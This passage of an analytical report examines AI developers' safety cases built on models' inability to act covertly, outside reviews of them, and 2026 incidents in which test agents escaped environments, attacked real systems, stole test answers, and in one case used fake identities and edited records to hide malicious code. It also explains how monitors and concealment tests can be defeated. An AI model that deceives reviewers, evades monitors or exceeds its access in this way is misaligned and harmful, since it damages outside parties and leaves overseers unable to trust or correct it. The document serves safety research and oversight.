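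The later Gemini results suggest that four months was not unreasonably long for stealth, which hardly changed between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It may have been too long for awareness, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came out about three months after Gemini 3 Pro and almost always passed three tests that every earlier model had failed most of the time. If awareness continues to improve, DeepMind will have to base the whole argument on a lack of stealth, using a handful of tests, two of which the reviewers found really useful.

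In DeepMind's defence, it does not rely on the old case alone. It tests new models at regular intervals and after any large jump in ability, and says it keeps a "safety buffer" large enough that models should not cross a critical level between tests. In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also made stealth and situational awareness a formal capability level that triggers periodic risk assessments. Frequent testing can serve much of the purpose of an expiry date, provided that the tests can still tell a stealthy model from an incapable one. But a sufficiently stealthy model would defeat tests of stealth, and DeepMind has not explained how it would detect this.

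The reviewers could not establish whether the case had influenced DeepMind's decision to release Gemini 2.5 or was only research. They judged it by the standard for a real deployment decision, which is demanding for an exploratory paper, and they say its gaps reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind.

The reviewers also give DeepMind a good deal of credit. DeepMind published its tests for others to use, laid out its argument step by step and listed objections to it, and the reviewers found the argument "unusually explicit" compared with most public justifications for releasing a model. They could criticise it in this much detail only because DeepMind had put it in a form that people could check.

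### Should the inability argument stay?

In August 2026, two of the reviewers and four new colleagues looked at DeepMind's safety case from a customer's point of view. Their paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), describes a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in car factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write its software. Engineers often reuse a supplier's safety case for a component they buy, so the team tried to build RobotCorp's case on DeepMind's.

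This did not work very well. DeepMind's claim was about Google's own workplace, and a customer gets the model without Google's overseers. DeepMind was also concerned with severe harm, which the reviewers took to start at $1 billion, while RobotCorp could not accept a loss of more than $10 million, a single death or more than one casualty. Finally, nobody had resolved the defeaters.

RobotCorp wanted the chance of unacceptable harm over three months to be below 1 in 10,000. Its case came to rely on other safeguards and kept the inability argument only as additional support. Of the 18 defeaters that Barrett and colleagues list for the combined case, 11 apply to the inability argument. Many of these would defeat the case if the company relied on that argument alone, but they matter much less when it has other safeguards. Barrett and colleagues also noted that the case is not quite consistent,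 because it criticises DeepMind's argument in one place and relies on it in another. They saw "a strong case for removing the inability related branch" and expect to leave it out of future versions.

They also argue, more generally, that inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems as models improve. They cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in the Hugging Face incident.

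Two people worked on both this analysis and the April review, so it does not independently confirm the review, and its subject, RobotCorp, is a fictional company. Barrett and colleagues replaced the inability argument with a control argument, but they had not gathered evidence for the new safeguards. They also changed the company's decision from whether to use the agent to whether to keep funding work on the controls. They have shown that DeepMind's argument gives poor support to another company's safety case, but not yet that a control argument would support it better.

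Even without the inability argument, RobotCorp needs tests of stealth to learn how capable a model its safeguards must withstand. Barrett and colleagues want developers to publish capability results in a form that customers can use for this purpose. A customer should plan for at least as much skill as the model shows on a stealth test, but shouldn't treat a failure as a reason to plan for less.

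## How did Anthropic's argument change as its models improved?

Google DeepMind never said what change in its models would end its inability case. Anthropic has faced the same problem publicly because it keeps publishing new versions of its argument. Four of the reports it issued between October 2025 and August 2026 show the changes most clearly. In each, Anthropic assesses whether its strongest models might contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own, but it uses the models' limitations differently each time.

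The main worry in these reports is sabotage. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, the second of the four, defines this as an AI with powerful access inside an organisation tampering with its systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic is an obvious target because its staff use Claude models to write code, generate training data and carry out research. A misaligned model could alter the results of a safety experiment and leave the company trusting a safeguard that doesn't work.

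Anthropic calls the documents risk reports rather than safety cases. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they were describing the risk as they saw it, not arguing that it was below a level chosen in advance. They gave no number because they did not think anyone understood the routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability.

| Report | Models | Main claims | What inability had to show | Key evidence | Risk rating |
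|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | The model is unreliable on complex tasks, poor at deception and unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. | It cannot carry out long, hidden plans. | It made clear errors on long tasks and kept mentioning its hidden task. | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Dangerous goals are unlikely, tests found none, the model could not have hidden them, and it is limited in planning unseen. | It cannot fool the tests of its goals. | It was significantly better than earlier models at hidden side tasks. | Very low, but not negligible |
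| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The model may be able to do every harmful task if unmonitored and free to retry, but safeguards, good behaviour and limits on covert action keep the risk down. | It cannot act covertly and reliably enough. | It finished hidden side tasks unnoticed about 4 to 5 per cent of the time. | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | There are eight claims, the first being that strong covert capabilities are unlikely. | It cannot hide the warning signs on which other claims depend. | Claude models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. | Low |

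### Too unreliable for a long deception

The first report, by Anthropic (2025), was a trial run that the company's policy did not yet require. It made three claims about Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when the drafting began:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
- On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
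- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

The first two are inability claims, and they support each other. Opus 4 still made occasional mistakes in two- and three-digit arithmetic, and it had tried to receive payments through account numbers it had made up. Anthropic reasoned that such a model would also make mistakes when attempting sabotage, and would fail visibly often enough for staff to notice the tendency and add safeguards.

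Tests of concealment gave similar results. In SHADE-Arena, a model receives an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and a monitor tries to catch it doing the second. When Opus 4 reasoned at length, it could not keep the side task out of its written reasoning, which made it far easier to catch than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. In another test, Anthropic told the model to do machine learning research badly on purpose. Its work was generally either bad enough that a weaker model often caught it, or good enough to count as adequate. Anthropic said it was not highly confident that it had brought out the model's best performance on any of these tests.

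Opus 4 might also have been pretending to be unreliable, but Anthropic gave three reasons to doubt it:

- Anthropic had trained the model hard to perform well, and sandbagging through such training would be difficult.
- The pretence would have worked against the model, because its unreliability limited how widely Anthropic used it and what it could reach.
- Earlier models had improved gradually, so a deceptive Opus 4 would have had to jump from real unreliability to high reliability plus a talent for hiding it.

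These are fairly good reasons for a model like Opus 4. The third would no longer hold if progress became sudden. The second is also less comforting than it seems, because it implies that Anthropic will give models wider access once they become reliable.

Anthropic concluded that its evidence was strongly reassuring about harms that require long, reliable and hidden work, but less so about harms that could result from one-off actions. We would expect this, since overseers have far fewer chances to notice a single act than a long campaign. Anthropic felt least able to rule out a model leaking company secrets to hurt its developer, although it also thought this route was the furthest from a catastrophe.

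An internal team that looks for faults in Anthropic's safety arguments reviewed the report, as did METR in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Both agreed with the rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it.

Unlike DeepMind, Anthropic stated conditions under which its argument would cover a later model. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so the report was already out of date for these two newer models when it appeared. During the last stages of METR's review, both models also showed signs of recognising when they were being tested. Anthropic took this as a warning that models might fairly soon be able to subvert many of its assessments on purpose.

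### Could the model have fooled its examiners?

The claim about tens of minutes did not survive until the next report. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was highly capable, if not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, and METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours. Anthropic rebuilt the argument around whether the model had dangerous goals at all:

1. Models trained by Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.
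2. An alignment assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals. This assessment included simulated situations, study of the model's internals, monitoring of early use and tests by outsiders.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from an assessment of this kind.
4. Its limited ability to reason opaquely and carry out complex long-term plans makes ambitious harm very difficult while safeguards are in place.

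In October, Anthropic discussed possible deception as a caveat under each claim. In February, it addressed deception in a separate claim, because the second claim is weak without it. A clean assessment is good evidence about Opus 4.6 only if the model could not have faked the result.

In the report, Anthropic also judged serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing it, but "highly plausible" if models did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. It expected that people would probably give that much freedom to models about as capable as its own research scientists. Both premises of an inability argument would then weaken together, because the same improvement that makes a model capable of sabotage also leads people to check its work much less.

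The first claim relied partly on how similar Opus 4.6 was to Claude Opus 4.5, which had been in wide use without showing signs of coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic warned that this reasoning could not show that all its future models would be safe. Each new model may closely resemble the last, but after several steps the newest may have little in common with the model people know best.

METR had an unredacted copy of the report and answers to more than two dozen questions when it wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was less satisfied with the report's reasons for that conclusion.

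| February claim | METR's view | Anthropic's reply or later report |
|---|---|---|
| Training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals. | Mostly agreed. Anthropic had looked mainly at reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but other stages of training could also cause misalignment. | In private, Anthropic gave METR more information about what its training rewards, and METR downgraded one of its objections from significant to minor. |
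| The assessment found no dangerous goals. | Agreed, but the model may have recognised that it was being tested. | The August report lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes as a limitation. |
| The model could not have hidden such goals. | Uncertain. The evidence about concealment was limited, and Anthropic had not trained the model to see how well it could do. | In August, Anthropic claimed that strong covert capabilities were "unlikely" and listed possible error about this as a limitation. |
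| The model is limited in opaque reasoning and long plans. | Agreed, but the evidence for an upper limit on its autonomy was very weak. | In April, Anthropic accepted that a newer model might be able to do every task in the harmful routes under some conditions. |

The third claim was the only one of the four that METR did not at least mostly agree with. One reason was that METR had noticed Opus 4.6 often justifying incomplete work in its written reasoning by calling a problem "expected" or "directionally correct". Anthropic had written that none of the misbehaviour it knew of involved an apparent attempt to obscure things from a monitor that could read the model's reasoning. METR thought these rationalisations were some sign of a tendency to do that. They may also be ordinary sloppiness, which would look much the same to someone reading the reasoning.

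Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to do so. It called this concerning, but not enough to overturn its other conclusions. It later told METR that the experiment had methodological flaws and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undiscovered flaws.

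METR's other main objection was to the evidence about autonomy. The report relied mainly on a small survey of employees to show that Opus 4.6 could not do more than Anthropic thought. METR doubted that a survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities, and wanted more testable predictions about which long tasks the model could and could not do. The criticism is fair, but METR's own time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 was too imprecise to supply a firm upper limit either.

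METR also said that weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident had made it more confident. That is reasonable evidence for a review, but it comes too late to help a company decide whether to release a model, and it is never available for a model used only inside the company.

METR also reviewed a revised report that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR (2026) expected the public version to include similar changes.

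### Able to do the work, but not unnoticed

In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described "a striking leap in scores" on many benchmarks. That made it harder to argue from the good record of earlier models, and it was also hard to argue that the new model lacked the skills for sabotage. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic accepted that it might be able to do every task in the routes to harm if nobody monitored it and it was free to retry.

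For these routes, Anthropic had therefore abandoned an inability argument in Clymer and colleagues' strict sense, which does not take safeguards into account. It relied instead on limits on how covertly and reliably the model could act, evidence that the model was not seriously misaligned, and monitoring.

A model's limited reliability protects Anthropic only if someone is watching, because a model whose failures go unnoticed can try again. In April, Anthropic therefore still argued partly from the model's inability to undermine oversight, but it could no longer make that argument without also relying on control.

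The April report considered three abilities that a model would need in order to act covertly.

**Opaque reasoning** is reasoning that a model does without writing it out in a form people can read. If a plan is too complicated for a model to work out this way, the model has to write its reasoning down, where a monitor may find it. Anthropic had already relied on this argument for Opus 4, which it expected would have to reason overtly to carry out many kinds of complex sabotage.

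However, written reasoning is an incomplete record. In October Anthropic noted that Opus 4 did not consistently reveal everything that influenced its answers. It also admitted that its training had probably discouraged the model from writing harmful things in its reasoning. This is worrying because another model trained that way learned to disguise its plans while still making them. Anthropic moved away from the practice in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

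Some harms require more opaque reasoning than others. An AI system would need a great deal of planning to keep up a false story for a week, but might need hardly any to approve one bad change. A limit on opaque reasoning therefore gives more assurance against sustained campaigns than against single harmful acts.

**Secret-keeping** is the ability to hide a goal or a piece of knowledge. This is harder for an AI model than for a human spy, because a model talks to huge numbers of people at once. Suppose every copy of a model has the same hidden goal and keeps it secret in 99.99 per cent of conversations. The model would then reveal the goal about a hundred times in a million conversations, although somebody would have to notice and believe it.

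Anthropic's best evidence on whether models can keep secrets comes from models that its researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic reported in February that models trained to lie about certain things readily admitted it when pressed. In another project, the researchers used heavy-handed training to give a model a hidden objective, then needed another round of intensive training to stop it from confessing. That suggests that small accidents in training are unlikely to produce a model that keeps secrets well. But the researchers mostly used models between Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were less capable than Opus 4.6, let alone Mythos Preview.

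A model may also take on a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations, and neither pursue nor hide it in others. Anthropic calls this "context-dependent misalignment". Questioning such a model in an ordinary conversation would reveal nothing, even if it was bad at lying, because it would have nothing to hide there. Anthropic conceded in February that its case against this kind of misalignment was somewhat weaker and depended more on exactly which situations it had tested.

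The April report pairs care with **decisive action**, which means choosing the right moment and succeeding without a string of visible failures first. This ability matters most for one-off acts, about which Anthropic had been least reassuring in October. In a test of whether a model could time its sabotage so that occasional checks would miss it, Opus 4 did extremely poorly in the conditions most like real use. It was "somewhat competent" when the situations in which it was watched differed obviously from those in which it wasn't. These October results came from ordinary instructions, with no extra effort to improve the model's performance.

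A long campaign needs all three of these abilities, and a failure of any one could expose it. For a single act, the model may only need to do a little opaque reasoning and stay silent briefly, so a company that wants to rule out such an act has to rely heavily on the model being indecisive or careless.

SHADE-Arena tests some of this in combination, because a model succeeds only if it completes a hidden side task and the monitor misses it. *Covert Capabilities*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded about 4 to 5 per cent of the time in realistic settings that allowed it to reason at length. The rate was between 0 and 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and below 1 per cent for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

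The scores are low, and the increase is small. Some of the other 95 per cent of Mythos Preview's attempts may have failed because the model could not finish the work, not because a monitor caught it. The scores also depend on the monitor, so a company with a worse one should expect a higher rate of unnoticed success.

Whether 5 per cent is low enough depends on how likely the model is to try. Suppose a model gets one opportunity to cause a catastrophe and has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding unnoticed if it tries. To keep the overall risk below 0.1 per cent, the example threshold that Clymer and colleagues use, the chance that it tries must be below 0.1/5, or 2 per cent. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, the chance that it tries could be as high as 20 per cent. Real catastrophes would be harder to bring about than test tasks, so these numbers show only that a developer has to be surer that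 the model is not misaligned as its covert ability grows.

Anthropic still rated the risk "very low" but added that it was "higher than for previous models". It also thought it would need to improve its safeguards faster to keep the risk low.

### Eight claims and a shared weakness

The August report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic calls only Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used both heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. The step from Mythos 5 to Model 2 was smaller than the earlier one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

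Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive, meaning that it shows up across a wide range of situations, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts is low.
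5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown, pervasive misalignment.
7. The report's account of the possible routes to harm is good enough.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody deliberately engineered is low.

Anthropic uses the term "covert capabilities" for a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate the model's behaviour and limit the damage. A model with strong covert capabilities could reason, plan or act against its overseers without leaving signs they would notice.

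The first claim supports several others rather than stating that any particular risk is low. Those claims rely on the absence of warning signs as evidence that nothing is wrong, which makes sense only if a misaligned model would probably have shown such signs.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose that we start with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model is severely misaligned, and that an aligned model never shows warning signs. If a misaligned model is bad at concealment, tests and monitoring might reveal it 90 per cent of the time. A clean record then reduces our suspicion to about 1 per cent:

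(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 0.011

If a misaligned model is good at concealment, tests and monitoring might reveal it only 10 per cent of the time. The same clean record then reduces our suspicion only to about 9 per cent:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90) ≈ 0.091

Even moderate doubt about the first claim makes a considerable difference. If we think there is a 30 per cent chance that the model is good at concealment, our suspicion after a clean record is almost 4 per cent, more than three times as high as when we were sure the model was bad at concealment.

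The third claim shows how a failure would spread. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence:

- experience with earlier models, which suggests that severe, pervasive misalignment is "unlikely";
- experiments in deliberately bad training, which suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely";
- the particular training of these models, which also makes it "somewhat unlikely";
- the alignment assessment, which makes it "unlikely".

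None of these lines of evidence alone supports "very unlikely", but together they might, if they are sufficiently independent. If each cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a quarter, four independent lines would cut them to 1/256 of their original value. But the first and last both rely on warning signs being visible. A model that could hide those signs would undermine both, and the other two would cut the odds only to 1/16.

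Anthropic does not have a strong fallback if the third claim is wrong. Its sixth claim is only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment. The report's argument about this worst case therefore depends mostly on the model not having such misalignment, and much of the evidence for that depends on the first claim.

The fifth claim depends less on the model being incapable. For harms that Anthropic could still reverse, it expects a misaligned model to make many attempts, many of them where monitors are running, so staff would notice at least one and respond in time. Like any argument from repeated chances, this one could fail if the same blind spot hides every attempt. Anthropic makes a separate argument about irreversible harms, where one success could be enough.

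The first claim is hard to confirm by testing, because a model with enough covert ability could fail the tests on purpose, just as a sufficiently stealthy model would defeat DeepMind's tests of stealth. Anthropic can partly avoid this problem with evidence that depends less on the model's cooperation, such as the slow improvement of earlier models, studies of a model's internals, or training that rewards success at concealment. METR complained in March that Anthropic had not used that last method for its February report. In August, Anthropic listed as limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get larger. Since 2025, gradual progress has been one of Anthropic's main reasons for thinking that models are not hiding what they can do, so a sudden change would weaken that argument.

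### The same model with a higher rating

In June 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 "very low". It corrected the summary of its system card, which had mistakenly given the rating as "low" (Anthropic, 2026). Two months later, the official rating was "low".

Mythos 5 had not become more capable in the meantime. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed the change to incidents in which its models had carried out real cyberattacks during tests. Anthropic kept the new rating when it released Claude Fable 5.1, saying the rating reflected "increased uncertainty" after those disclosures. It later judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow, because the models had pursued only the exercises they were given and had sometimes tried to stop.

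The incidents were mainly evidence about propensity. They made it less safe to assume that a model would behave well when it had an opportunity to do harm, so Anthropic depends more on the models' limitations and on monitoring. They did not directly contradict the first claim, because they did not show that Mythos 5 was better at concealment than the company had thought.

The changes in Anthropic's argument are more informative than the changes in its risk ratings, which are rather crude. In April, Anthropic thought the risk had risen but kept the label at "very low". In August it changed the label to "low", although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Without numbers, nobody can tell whether that step means the risk doubled or grew twentyfold.

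### Outside checks on the August report

In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers with this kind of access can check whether a conclusion follows from the company's evidence, but not whether a model would have done better on a test of concealment if the company had tried harder, which is the main question about the first claim.

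METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the section on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If so, models may have been doing a larger share of the work inside Anthropic than the company recognised, and more of that work would need checking.

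Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and METR's confidence in March depended partly on that. Model 2 can have no such record because only Anthropic's staff use it. The staff may well notice more than the public would, because they know what to look for, but a misaligned model could also corrupt their research.

Anthropic's first claim also depends on how much monitors can see. On 2 December the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which found from tests of models before release that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. If the reasoning becomes less informative, a model could get more past its monitor without becoming any better at deception, and the claim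 would be harder to defend.

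## What did AI systems do in the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents taking security tests broke into computers belonging to people who had nothing to do with the tests. News reports often described the agents as having escaped or gone rogue, but those words cover three kinds of behaviour that call for different responses. Suppose the overnight coding agent needs the payroll records to finish its job, and nobody has given it access to them:

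- It might take the records anyway, which is exceeding a limit to finish a task.
- It might delete the log entry that shows it took them, which is hiding the act.
- It might disable the alarm program although nothing in its job requires this, which is working against oversight for its own sake.

If the agent only takes the records, the company has a permissions problem that it can see in the log. But if the agent also edits the log, the company can no longer rely on it to check what else the agent did. An agent that disables the alarm for no reason connected with its job might well do so again on its next job, whatever that is.

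### Breaking into other people's systems

OpenAI disclosed the best-known case on 21 July. It had given agents a cybersecurity problem to solve inside an isolated test environment. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an agent instead found an unknown flaw in the environment and gained full access to the internet. Over five days it broke into several outside computers and then into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Kokotajlo (2026), who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, put the number of attackers at about a thousand in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*.

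If the agents were trying to get the answers, they exceeded a limit to finish a task, or at least to appear to have finished it. Stolen answers would also have misled the testers about what the agents could do, so cheating on a test undermines oversight even when it isn't aimed at the overseers.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged a serious incident but called a lawsuit over it "completely without merit". The suit asks a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. The UN's scientific panel took a graver view than OpenAI and linked the incident to loss of control.

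After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described three cases, and the company found a fourth in August. In each test, a Claude model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did because someone had misconfigured the environment.

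- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, but stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used one security company's credentials to enter its live database.

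The library removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, so the harm was probably much smaller than it could have been. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no person intervened.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the exercise in any of the four cases. The cases are therefore examples of models exceeding a limit to finish a task, although it is less clear whether the models knew they were exceeding it.

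### Did the models know the targets were real?

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September it changed its mind and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

Three experiments on the Mythos 5 case contributed to the change. In the first, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions, one at a time. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results were probably from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1 per cent as real.

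Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real. At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays with the stronger evidence, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped using its original route only when told unambiguously that it was on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

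The third experiment tested a reminder to stay within the task. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time three turns later. If this holds more generally, a rule given to an agent may have little influence hours later.

Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Neither is concealment, but one result suggests that the model's answers depend partly on whether it expects people to read them. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 27 per cent of its answers when told that operators would not read them, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic does not consider this a large effect.

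### Deceiving a software maintainer

The clearest deception came in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. The Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

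In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the Institute has found no evidence of resulting harm.

Here the model did hide its act from a person whose review was meant to keep bad code out, like the two engineers' review at the software company. But the Institute did not report that any agent tried to deceive the Institute's own staff, attack its systems or break out of the secure part of the test environment. It concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

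One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. These agents made their own shared record, whereas the agents in Vaid's experiments picked up methods from one that the experimenter had built for them.

The Institute followed up with simulated experiments. Agents on long jobs regularly compress their history into a summary to keep working. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added details suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With about four of these details, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was outside its task. With 16 details, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs.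 When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

An overseer who stopped this agent and questioned it would therefore have received the right answer, but the agent would still have gone on to do the wrong thing. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training has favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supports that reasoning. They lack the details of Anthropic's training needed to confirm this.

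They also tested eight models on 100 other simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the other six in 8 per cent or fewer. When Claude Opus 5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, which is a reason to expect less restraint from a more capable model with the same tendencies.

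XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) noted that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about why newer Claude models did better. Anthropic thinks that more alignment training may explain some of the improvement. The Institute's researchers could not rule out that the newer models had become better at recognising the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Both explanations may be partly true, but only Anthropic's implies that the models would also behave better when they do not suspect a test.

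### Lesser cases

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, some of them on US government websites. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real site, accessed data that required a fee or a token, and got round limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones.

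The last example is arguably the most relevant to oversight, because the limit was on the model's own tool rather than on someone else's website. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's judgement.

| Case | Exceeded a limit to finish a task | Hid the act | Worked against oversight for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
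| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes, apparently to get test answers | Unclear, but stolen answers would have misled the testers | Not the apparent aim |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Yes, though the models often described the targets as simulated | Anthropic found no attempt | Anthropic found no sign |
| UK AISI's test | Yes | Yes, from the project's maintainer | AISI attributes the acts to the task |
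| Anthropic's October cases | Yes | Not among the behaviours Anthropic listed | Not among the behaviours Anthropic listed |

### What the overseers missed

Anthropic found the January incident in August. In July, it had searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, but it had wrongly left out the set of records containing the incident. It came across that set only while gathering material for METR.

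The misconfiguration lasted for a similar reason. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed it to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. People who believe an agent is offline have little reason to watch for it attacking real companies. An inability argument can fail in the same way when people assume a barrier exists and nobody checks.

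Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million records. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent, for review. Anthropic used Claude to review these, which would have taken a person more than 750 working years at ten minutes each. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

That is reassuring about open misbehaviour, but a Claude reviewer may share blind spots with the Claude models it reviews. Anthropic found a related weakness when it tested its newer monitors on the old incidents. The monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event caught every case except Mythos 5, where the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors designed to block actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably.

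A model can therefore mislead its overseers unintentionally. If its reasoning produces a false account of what it is doing, a monitor that trusts that reasoning may accept the account too. A model could get past such a monitor even if it lacked covert capabilities as Anthropic defines them, since that definition requires intent.

The Institute was much quicker. The behaviour began on 25 July, and on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended every run within an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor for the test. The Institute also admitted that some of its instructions were faulty and led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules.

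People outside a company may not hear about an incident the company has discovered. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents broke into a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another. OpenAI officials reportedly knew about the incident for weeks before the public learned of it in September.

Tests before release gave little warning either. Anthropic admitted that its audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tried a security exercise that could not be solved within the rules and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The incidents contributed to its decision to raise its risk rating.

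These delays make the lack of evidence for deliberate concealment less reassuring. The agent in the January incident went unnoticed for seven months even though it hid nothing. An agent trying to hide would presumably have been harder to find.

### Sabotage in simulation

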